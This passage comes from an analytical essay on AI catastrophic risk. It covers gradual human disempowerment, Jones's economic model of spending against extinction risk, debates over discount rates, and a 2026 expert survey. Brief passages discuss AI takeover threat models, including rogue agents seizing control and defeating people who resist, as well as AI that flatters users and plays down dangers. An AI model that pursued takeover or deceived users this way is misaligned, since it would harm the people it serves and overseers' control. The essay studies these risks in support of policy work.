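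*Memetic Capture* (2026) places the start of the process in culture, because people's values guide how they vote and what they regulate. It treats the matter as already proven, arguing that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics, shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. Its only source for this is a 2014 publication, which is too little evidence for so large a claim. Even if the claim is true, it shows that algorithms can influence people, while the argument of Kulveit and colleagues requires a culture that no longer depends on people at all.

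The comparison with rentier states supports weaker conclusions than some writers draw from it. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing tokens (the small units of text that AI models process), says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not depend on them. That is a doubtful description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services but citizens have little say in government. Their situation is closer to relative disempowerment than to absolute disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive this kind of income if the institutions come first.

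David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, offered two other precedents in a podcast interview by Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. These cases show that owning nearly everything does not guarantee lasting power. They are less useful as examples of quiet decline, since Charles I of England was deposed and executed after a civil war. In both cases other people gained the power, so neither shows that all of humanity could lose it.

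### Everyone, or everyone but a few

Tom Davidson disputes that last step in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the companies and the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, companies can produce so many AI systems that their wages fall to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. People with money also decide which culture sells. Davidson expects that people harmed by AI entertainment would visibly do badly and that others would copy those who were flourishing.

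But only a small minority own much capital, so his argument implies that power would become extremely concentrated. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose control of AI that does what they want. There are few enough of them to make agreements, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though engineers have solved technical alignment are a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

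For most people, the outcome Davidson expects could be nearly as bad as the one he doubts. If a few hundred people own everything and need nothing from the other eight billion, the rest have lost their influence too. The rulers might be generous, since feeding everyone would take a tiny part of their wealth, and human rulers could change their minds later, but nobody could force them to share. Davidson's objection is therefore a reason to think AI is less likely to end up in charge, but ordinary incentives could still lead to catastrophe.

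Kulveit had already written about replies of this kind in a February 2025 post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. People tell him that the state will share out the wealth, that democratic culture will keep the state honest, and that economic or political measures will protect the culture. He finds each reply reasonable alone, but all the systems they rely on are losing their need for people at the same time. Davidson's owners, for example, keep their shares only as long as courts and police protect their property. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, someone who lives entirely on dividends cannot earn more.

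Kulveit also argues that companies and governments will probably build the most capable systems, so solving the technical problem of alignment may produce AI that serves those organisations faithfully and serves everyone else only when that suits the organisations. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI is wise and cares about their interests. Both can be right, because Kulveit is talking about an AI that obeys whoever controls it, while Davidson is talking about one that tries to do what is good for people.

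Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers, because customers prefer such systems. Users adopt beliefs that justify handing over more and more decisions to AI. People who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies and control a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson doubts that such half-aligned AI would last, since people could use millions of AI systems to improve it. Whether they would do so depends on whether enough customers or governments want the improvement.

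### Whether slow harms are easier to reverse

Davidson's most practical objection is that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can be left for later. If an AI or a group of plotters seizes power quickly, people may see the danger only when it is too late, so they have to prepare in advance. People would be able to see a gradual process while it was happening, and by then they would understand it better and have better AI to help them.

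This is a good reason not to design detailed remedies for an economy that nobody has seen yet. But to reverse a harm, people have to notice it, agree to act and still have the power to do so. A slow process gives them more time to notice, but this one also takes away their power to act. Suppose voters lose 5% of their remaining influence every year. If the loss becomes undeniable after 20 years, they have 36% of their original influence left to correct it, but only 13% if that takes 40 years. The deadline for action is when they can no longer win, which could be long before the worst harm.

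*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People can depend heavily on AI without this causing permanent disempowerment, just as they can depend on electricity and still regulate the companies that supply it.

Several things could make disempowerment hard to reverse. Automated security forces would not refuse orders, and a generation that never trained as engineers or judges could not easily take those jobs back from AI. Values could also become fixed. Grey and Segerie imagine AI systems trained in the 1960s, with moral defects that many people at the time would not have seen as a problem. If such systems had run schools and courts ever since, later generations might have found it harder to change their minds.

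Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would resist long before that point. He says Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh model only the feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. English textile workers resisted automation by smashing power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

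Jedlička is right that a forecast without opposition is incomplete, but opposition can fail. He says himself that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest, and fear that governments with AI surveillance could stop it before it grows. They also warn that if only some countries limit AI, the strongest economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence. Jedlička's alternative is also dangerous. He thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself. His critique makes a quiet decline seem less likely and a violent struggle more likely, so it may not reduce the expected harm.

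Regulation can still work while people have power, as RealPage's settlement with the federal government suggests. Kulveit and colleagues discuss larger measures, including taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, faster democratic procedures, and AI delegates to argue for individuals' interests. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule forbids, the more a company gains by evading it. They admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

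Gradual disempowerment is hard to address partly because there is no single machine to fix. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to happen after companies release AI, by managing how society adopts it and making sure people can meet their needs. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for trouble building up across many banks. For decisive risks, she instead recommends central control of advanced AI development.

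If Davidson is right that people will understand the problem better later, the measures worth taking early are those that keep later correction possible. The early token tax that *Position* argues for is one such measure, because a government has more reason to pass it while it still depends on its citizens. Monitoring is another, since it would show whether people are losing influence at all.

### How capable the AI would have to be

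The first stages of gradual disempowerment require only AI that already exists, but the last stage requires far more capable AI. A government can do without its citizens only if machines can do nearly everything citizens do, including growing food, repairing power lines and patrolling streets. An AI agent that wanted to survive without humanity would need much the same abilities, as well as goals that conflict with human interests and the skill to defeat people who tried to stop it. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require those goals or that skill, but it does require companies and governments to adopt AI very widely.

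People who dismiss rogue agents because they think such capable machines are centuries away should therefore also doubt that corporate harm will end in permanent disempowerment. But if those machines may arrive soon, as others expect, the small scale of corporate harm today is not enough reason to assume it will stay small. Kasirzadeh's blackout is an exception, since cyberattacks and riots do not require AI that can replace everyone. However, if machines cannot replace people, the survivors still have work to do and a chance to rebuild, so it is harder to argue that the collapse would be permanent.

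Kulveit concedes that his argument about gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control comes first. For example, if there is a 10% chance that an agent takes over first, and a 20% chance of gradual disempowerment if none does, the overall chance of gradual disempowerment is 90% × 20%, or 18%. He adds that a gradual loss of influence makes coups more likely, so some work to prevent one would also reduce the risk of the other.

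## Charles Jones's estimate of what to spend, and the effect of discounting

A government that took the risk of extinction from AI seriously would still have to decide how much to spend on reducing it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, who teaches at Stanford's business school, applied the methods economists use for road safety and pollution to this question. His main estimate counts only people alive today, so it does not depend on Bostrom's calculation of what is lost in extinction.

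Jones's rough calculation uses a dollar value for a life. American agencies estimate this value from how much money people accept for taking small risks, such as the extra pay for dangerous jobs, and usually arrive at $10 million or more. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000. Gross domestic product (GDP) per person in the United States is about $85,000 a year, so removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth more than a year's output. If the danger comes within two decades, paying that sum in yearly instalments would take about 5% of GDP.

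Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He argues only that a society has already accepted a loss of that size because of a smaller risk, and does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

However, the $100,000 is the value of eliminating the risk entirely, which nobody knows how to do. How much a government should spend depends on how far the money would lower the risk.

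### The equation and its inputs

Jones models a typical person who divides income between consumption and safety over a period of about ten years. At the end of the period humanity either dies out or survives, and spending on safety makes survival more likely. The person should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar does no more good there than it would do as consumption. At that point:

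spending on safety ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of the average American's consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so he suggests that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile. Effectiveness, risk and the value of a life play much the same roles as the fraction averted, the probability and the severity in the formula for priority.

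For a fuller answer, Jones has to specify how the risk shrinks as spending grows. He splits it into a part that no amount of money can remove and a part that money can:

remaining risk = fixed part + removable part × e^(−k × spending)

With this curve, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. To set k, he asks how much of the removable part would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on it, and takes half as his starting value. The model then recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also varied the inputs one at a time:

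| Input | Starting value (gives 15.8%) | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 0.5% gives 8.3% | 2% gives 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% gives 5.9% | 80% gives 20.8% |
| Part of that share removed by a year's GDP | 50% | 20% gives 7.2% | 80% gives 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million gives 8.3% | $15 million gives 20.2% |
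| Years until the danger | 10 | 5 gives 16.9% | 20 gives 10.2% |
| Future people counted | None | – | As many as are alive now gives 29.5% |

Counting future people makes the largest single change to Jones's recommended spending, which nearly doubles when he adds only as many of them as there are people alive today.

The risk, the removable share and the value of a life all have the same influence, because the model uses only their product. Halving either the risk or the value of a life lowers the recommended spending to 8.3%. But some of these inputs could be much further off than others. Jones considers values of a life between $5 million and $15 million, a threefold range, while people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The recommended spending is zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if money is only a fifth as effective as Jones assumes.

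Timing matters much less. The yearly share to spend is about the same for a danger five years away as for one ten years away, and somewhat lower for one twenty years away because there are more years in which to spend. The share also falls when spending is very effective, since a smaller sum then achieves most of the reduction in risk.

To allow for all this uncertainty at once, Jones ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs, but zero in a third. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and that Jones believes the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

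### Whether the money would work

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the rough calculation. Spending that much for ten years would cost the average American about $134,000. It would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model's answer seems to be high because it includes only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts for ten.

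If the loss counts in every year, the starting values justify no spending, and the first dollar pays for itself only when the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, which is the median estimate among machine-learning researchers (though their estimate isn't limited to the next ten years), the corrected equation gives optimal spending of roughly 8% of GDP a year. The simulations have the same problem, so their average of 8.1% is probably much too high for risks below 2%.

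Even the corrected figures depend on how effective Jones assumes spending to be, and he has no data on this. On his starting values, the first $310 billion would lower the chance of extinction by only about one in 29,000. Depending on the quality of the research, a programme might achieve more than that with far less money, or achieve nothing however much it spent.

In his slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions the paper's effectiveness figure of 0.01 and asks what society would be buying. In the pandemic the cost of protection was clear, because shops and offices closed. Many proposals for making AI safer would slow its development, and the model leaves out the benefits that people would lose by waiting. He also doubts the probabilities, because AI researchers' survey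 answers may depend on how the questions are framed. But another of his points suggests that Jones may be leaving out some harm, because the model counts only deaths, and mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power could be catastrophic without killing anyone.

Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk but doubts that governments will do so on the scale Jones suggests. Preventing a worldwide AI disaster benefits every country, so each country is tempted to let others pay for it. This is less of a problem with spending on safer roads, where most of the benefit goes to the paying country's own citizens.

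She tests this on asteroids, which also threaten everyone. By her generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on detecting and deflecting them, and this has lowered the average American's chance of dying in a collision over ten years by about 12 in a million. That is roughly 4,000 lives at about $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life at risk ten years from now. The comparison is evidence of what governments pay rather than what they should pay. Asteroid defence is also easier to buy, because engineers know what a successful deflection looks like, and NASA showed in 2022 that it could change an asteroid's path.

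### A smaller bill

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar case for a much smaller sum. They expect a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion in total. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

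Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even at $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this sum to $646 billion, using a rate of 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate federal guidance calls for. They calculate that about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

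The interests of present people are therefore enough to justify the programme if it works as well as Shulman and Thornley assume. They think this matters politically, because a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that.

The 0.1 points are a judgement, like Jones's figure for effectiveness. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They consider this a low estimate and think 0.5 points is more realistic. Even at 0.1 points, their spending would be roughly 20 times as effective as the same sum on Jones's starting values. Some of that difference is reasonable, since they chose specific measures against three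 dangers, while Jones doesn't list what the money would buy.

Only about $10 billion of their budget is for AI, and most of the rest is for defences against pandemics, so we can't infer much about AI safety alone from the overall result. At their prices and discount rate, though, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That is a far easier test to pass than the one for spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the case for some extra spending on AI safety is much stronger than the case for Jones's totals.

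### The Ramsey formula

The 7% rate cut Shulman and Thornley's benefit roughly in half because the lives would be saved at the end of the decade. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys the long debate about how economists should choose such a rate. They usually start from a formula that Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. The term δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly reduction in the weight given to people's welfare merely because it comes later. With δ at 1%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, the discount rate is 3%.

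Only δ is a preference for having things sooner. The other part, ηg, is a reason to give less weight to a dollar that goes to richer people in the future. That reason applies less easily to deaths, because being rich does not make dying less bad. Richer people also pay more to stay alive. Lashkari cites estimates that the value of a life rises by 0.5% to 1% for every 1% rise in income. At the top of that range, and with η at 1, the growing value of a life cancels ηg, so only δ reduces the weight of a later death.

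Economists disagree sharply about δ. Mogensen (2019) recounts in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that this disagreement was a large part of a famous dispute over climate policy. William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% a year. Nicholas Stern thought it unethical to care less about people because they live later, and used 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first. At Nordhaus's rate, a person's welfare a century from now gets 23% of the weight it would get today, and at Stern's rate it gets 90%. For welfare ten years from now, the figures are 86% and 99%.

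### Cowen and Parfit against preferring the sooner

The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992) that δ should be zero. They asked readers to imagine turning 21 and learning that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. Few people would accept that the delay makes this death trivial. But even at a discount rate of 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time counts as much as about 440 million deaths 2,000 years later.

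Cowen and Parfit also examined the reasons people give for discounting, and found that these tend to depend on something other than the date. For instance, predictions about the distant future are often unreliable, which is a reason to lower the probability of a predicted harm. But some harms call for a large reduction and others for almost none, so a fixed yearly percentage is a poor way to do this.

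Cowen and Parfit gave a similar answer to people who say that we owe more to our children than to our remote descendants. That might justify giving less weight to more distant kin, but not reducing the weight at a constant rate forever. We owe something even to strangers, so we should never give our descendants' interests less weight than those of strangers. Cowen and Parfit also didn't think that kinship or nationality excuses serious harm. A government may favour its own citizens when it distributes benefits, but they thought it would be wrong to move nuclear tests from Nevada to the South Pacific so that the radiation endangers foreigners instead of Americans.

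### Kinship and nearness as reasons to discount

Mogensen thinks the argument from kinship is better than this. A man who cares more about his wife than about strangers does not believe that strangers have a lower moral status. A generation can likewise favour its children over remote descendants without believing the descendants matter less in themselves. Mogensen also thinks special relationships affect how people should judge serious harm. Many people would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but not if that one were their own child.

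Mogensen accepts that a discount for kinship has to level off. A later government may therefore reject a plan that looked best to the earlier government that made it, a change many economists consider irrational. He replies that the later government acts for different people, who have closer ties to the generations then being born.

The need for discounting to level off rules out some rates that seem low. At 1.5% a year, one person alive now would count as much as 1,710 descendants living 500 years from now. Descendants should never count for less than living strangers, so anyone who accepted that ratio would also have to value one of their own people above 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen considers excessive.

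A further difficulty is that, for any given person or country, most future people will be someone else's descendants. Someone in a rich country is no more closely related to poor people in developing countries today than to the people who will live there in a century. Mogensen suggests that humanity as a whole can be the one making global decisions, such as those about climate change. He compares this to two mothers who can save two of three drowning people, each mother's child and a stranger, but only by working together. Neither has a special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save both children rather than the stranger. Similarly, the next generation as a whole consists of the children of everyone alive now.

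A worldwide AI disaster would also fit this description. But kinship gives us little reason to put less weight on a disaster ten years away, because most of its victims would be people already alive, including many of those who would have to pay to prevent it.

Harry Lloyd's *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021) defends a view that does apply to the next ten years. This view, Robust Temporalism, holds that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. Lloyd imagines someone trapped for life in a bunker who can disable only one of two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town in seventy years, when it will have 6,000 people. Many people Lloyd has discussed the case with would stop the first missile, and Robust Temporalism can explain why this would be right even though it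 saves fewer people.

Lloyd argues that nearness in time could work like friendship or shared nationality, which many philosophers already accept as grounds for stronger duties. He also considers the objection that people merely find the future harder to picture. He says this may explain why people neglect their own old age, but 5,000 strangers today are no easier to picture than 6,000 strangers living in much the same way seventy years from now.

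Lloyd finds some further support in a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick. Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year, and the median answer was 324. However, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and a death from pollution in 100 years were "equally bad". Lloyd answers that people can think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one.

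The bunker case is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone in the first town is alive now, while most of the second missile's victims have not been born, so people may be favouring those who already exist. They may also doubt that a missile will work after seventy years, even if the story says it will. Frederick suspected that some of his respondents doubted the promised long-term results.

Even if Lloyd is right, the discount need not be large. Choosing 5,000 people now over 6,000 in seventy years requires a rate of about 0.26% a year, and the median answer in Frederick's survey implies about 1.2%. At those rates, a death in ten years counts for 97% or 89% as much as a death today. Someone who agrees with Lloyd and uses such a rate is not making the nearness error, because they give nearness a definite weight and still count probability and severity in full.

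### Discounting harms A and B

The invented harms A and B show how much discounting can change a ranking. Both have 100,000 expected deaths, but A's are spread evenly over ten years and B's all fall in year ten. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death in year ten has a weight of 1 ÷ 1.03¹⁰, or about 0.74, so B's discounted total is about 74,000 deaths. A's total is about 85,000, because its deaths keep about 85% of their weight on average.

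| Discount rate | Weight A keeps | Weight B keeps | B's loss relative to A | Weight of a death in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 99% | Under 1% | 90% |
| 1.5% | 92% | 86% | 7% | 23% |
| 3% | 85% | 74% | 13% | 5% |
| 7% | 70% | 51% | 28% | 0.1% |

At a 3% discount rate, B loses about 13% relative to A. The two were equal before discounting, and they would be equal again if the same money averted 1.15% of B for every 1% of A. An error in B's probability could easily matter more than discounting. If the true chance is 2% instead of 1%, B comes out well ahead of A at every rate in the table.

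If B's disaster came in a hundred years instead of ten, a 3% rate would cut its weight to about 5,200 deaths, a sixteenth of A's. At the same rate, a billion people living on Earth for a billion years count for as much as a billion people living for about 33 years, which shrinks Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives to roughly 330 million. Anyone who ranks risks by their effects centuries from now therefore has to settle the argument about δ first. For an AI disaster expected within a decade or so, they can leave it open and work on the probability of disaster and the effectiveness of spending, because estimates of these differ by far more than 13%.

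## The 2026 survey of 272 experts and the treatment of the worst outcomes

Some of the most detailed recent estimates of the probability of an AI disaster come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts that Alexander Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds. After each round, the researchers anonymously share how the group answered and the reasons people gave, and the experts can revise their answers. This clears up disagreements caused by misunderstanding a question and leaves the real ones.

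Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds of the survey between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how bad the harm might be by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts.

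Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

### Neither kind of harm clearly comes first

Two of the 24 categories are close to autonomous-agent risk. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI with abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could lead to mass harm. "Misalignment" covers AI that pursues goals in conflict with what people want. Three others are closer to corporate-amplification harm: power centralisation, in which AI concentrates wealth and power in its owners' hands; competitive dynamics, in which companies or countries race each other and release unsafe systems; and inequality and unemployment.

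| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

On average, the experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of ending in catastrophe even with mitigations. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They overlap too much to tell which kind of harm such experts consider more likely to end in catastrophe. But the experts surveyed clearly did not think that corporate harms must stay small, or that dangerous AI is too far-fetched to worry about before 2030.

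The categories match the two families only loosely. Dangerous capabilities include the deliberate misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, which belongs to neither family. A race between companies makes both kinds of harm more likely. No category specifically covers companies that use AI to raise rents or refuse insurance claims, so the survey has no figure for the best-documented corporate harms.

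The categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under dangerous capabilities or under a separate category for weapons and cyberattacks. Experts may therefore have counted the same disaster several times, so adding up the percentages would be a mistake. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining them as if the risks were independent, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. Under that assumption, 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of catastrophe would give an 85% chance of at least one.

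The difference between the two scenarios suggests how much mitigation might achieve. Experts estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe by 58% for competitive dynamics, 44% for dangerous capabilities and 39% for power centralisation. One expert called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the companies that build AI are often best placed to profit from it. But the survey described the mitigations in a single sentence, so experts may have had different policies in mind, and nobody estimated their cost. A larger cut might also mean that experts thought some measures were already under way.

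### What worries experts and what they rate as severe

All 272 experts were also asked to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%). Both also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI, which includes trusting chatbots too much and becoming emotionally dependent on them, ranked 8th as a concern but 20th by severity.

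Saeri and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that experts could choose risks outside their own field, and may have chosen those that came to mind most easily, an effect known as the availability heuristic. Overreliance has many memorable examples. One expert mentioned the lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented.

The other explanation is that experts care about harms the severity scale leaves out. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, discrimination and loss of privacy, but none involves people losing their skills, judgement or friends. One expert chose overreliance because it "evolves silently" and is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it.

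People may worry about overreliance only because examples are easy to recall, in which case they are making the nearness error and the low severity rating is the better guide. Another possibility is that the severity scale omits real harm, which would make the rating too low. The survey data are public, so as a first check researchers could compare how often specialists in overreliance chose it with how often everyone else did. If its high rank came mostly from non-specialists, that would favour the first explanation.

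Concern and severity can also differ for a good reason. One expert was especially worried about people losing control over their own decisions because the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might all come within five years, and hardly anyone works on the problem. This is a judgement about priority, so an expert can, without contradiction, rate a risk's severity as low for the years up to 2030 and still think it needs work now.

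### No difference between a million deaths and extinction

The catastrophic level has no upper limit. It starts at one million deaths, $100 billion in financial loss, or a comparable harm of another kind, such as authoritarian rule that nobody can reverse. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the threshold requires, but an expert who expects extinction has to put points on the same level as one who expects a million deaths. The survey therefore estimates how likely catastrophes are, but not how large they would be. The table would look the same even if a typical catastrophe from dangerous capabilities killed 100 million people and one from power centralisation killed two million, which would make the first risk far more important.

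The thresholds for deaths and money also represent very different amounts of harm. At $10 million a life, the value in Charles Jones's main estimate, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial threshold. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers losing $100,000 jobs for a year would count as a catastrophe even if AI was making society as a whole better off. Others wrote that fraud or cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than $20 billion a year, or over $100 billion in five years. If those losses count, a catastrophe is almost certain, though most people will hardly notice it.

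For some other harms, the threshold may be too high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts who rated the same risk may also have pictured very different events. One expert rating power centralisation described large AI companies squeezing out start-ups, costing investors up to $10 billion. Another imagined a future in which people hand most of their decisions to systems owned by two companies.

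The average severity score makes differences in the chance of catastrophe even harder to see. To calculate it, the researchers counted negligible harm as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5, with the other levels in between. Dangerous capabilities scored 3.49 and false information 3.44, although the chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. The scores were close because experts thought false information more likely to do harm at the middle levels. Each step up the scale adds one point, but the steps represent very unequal increases in harm. In terms of deaths, level 2 means none, level 3 means up to 99, level 4 means up to a million, and level 5 means more than a million.

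The invented harms A and B show how badly such a score can mislead. A is certain to kill 100,000 people over ten years, so over that period it is certainly "severe" and scores 4. B has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people in year ten and a 99% chance of doing nothing, so its score is:

99% × 1 + 1% × 5 = 1.04

A and B have the same expected number of deaths, but A scores 4 out of 5 and B scores barely above the minimum of 1. Ranking them by the chance of catastrophe puts B first, because A has no chance of killing a million people.

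Over the survey's five years, B would score exactly 1, because its disaster comes too late to count. The five-year limit works like a discount factor that is 1 until September 2030 and 0 afterwards. Saeri and colleagues sensibly set the limit so that experts would judge from trends they could already observe. But anyone who uses the results to rank risks has to add later harms separately. One expert expected catastrophic decisions about the welfare and rights of AI systems in the 2030s, and could record this only in a written comment.

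### A longer tail for harm B

If B also has a 0.1% chance of killing a billion people, this adds a million expected deaths to the original 100,000, making B 11 times as bad as A. Ten elevenths of B's expected harm then comes from an outcome that almost certainly won't happen. If the chance of a billion deaths is instead one in a million, it adds only 1,000 expected deaths, and B is 1% worse than A.

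So the ranking depends on whether a very unlikely outcome has a chance of one in 1,000 or one in a million. This difference would barely change the scores on the survey's scale. B's score over ten years would rise from 1.040 to 1.044 if the chance were one in 1,000, and by almost nothing if it were one in a million. Past records do not help much either, because no technology has ever killed a billion people.

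Someone who puts B first because of the extra billion deaths therefore needs a reason to believe that the chance of those deaths is nearer one in 1,000. Relying only on being able to imagine them is the reverse error. But leaving out the worst outcomes because nobody has measured their probability amounts to assuming that it is zero, and that estimate needs a reason just as much.

### When the worst outcomes dominate

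Economists have studied this problem in the context of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that uncertainty about extreme outcomes can matter more than everything else in the calculation. The extreme end of a probability distribution is called its tail. Human height has a thin tail, because probabilities fall faster and faster as height increases, so a few people are 2.2 metres tall and nobody is four metres tall. In a fat tail, probabilities fall much more slowly. War deaths are a common example, since a few of the largest wars account for a big share of the total.

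Suppose a risk has a 1% chance of killing a million people and progressively smaller chances of killing ten million, 100 million or a billion. To show when the worst outcomes account for most of the expected deaths, the table compares a risk whose probability falls by a factor of 4 at each step with one whose probability falls by a factor of 20.

| Deaths | Chance if it falls by a factor of 4 | Expected deaths | Chance if it falls by a factor of 20 | Expected deaths |
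|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 0.25% | 25,000 | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| 100 million | 0.0625% | 62,500 | 0.0025% | 2,500 |
| 1 billion | 0.0156% | 156,250 | 0.000125% | 1,250 |

If probability falls by a factor of ten for each tenfold rise in deaths, the two changes cancel and every size of disaster contributes equally to expected deaths. If it falls by a factor of only 4, larger disasters contribute more, and the billion-death outcome accounts for over 60% of the total. With a factor of 20, omitting that outcome would miss only 7% of the total.

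Weitzman thought that poorly understood risks would tend to have fat tails, because people do not know which theory of them is right. For example, a forecaster might be 90% confident in a theory that puts the chance of a billion deaths at one in a billion, and give the remaining 10% to a theory that puts it at one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the theory the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. Even at 99% confidence in the first theory, the chance is still about one in 100,000. More years without a disaster do little to show which theory is right, because both predict that most years will pass without one.

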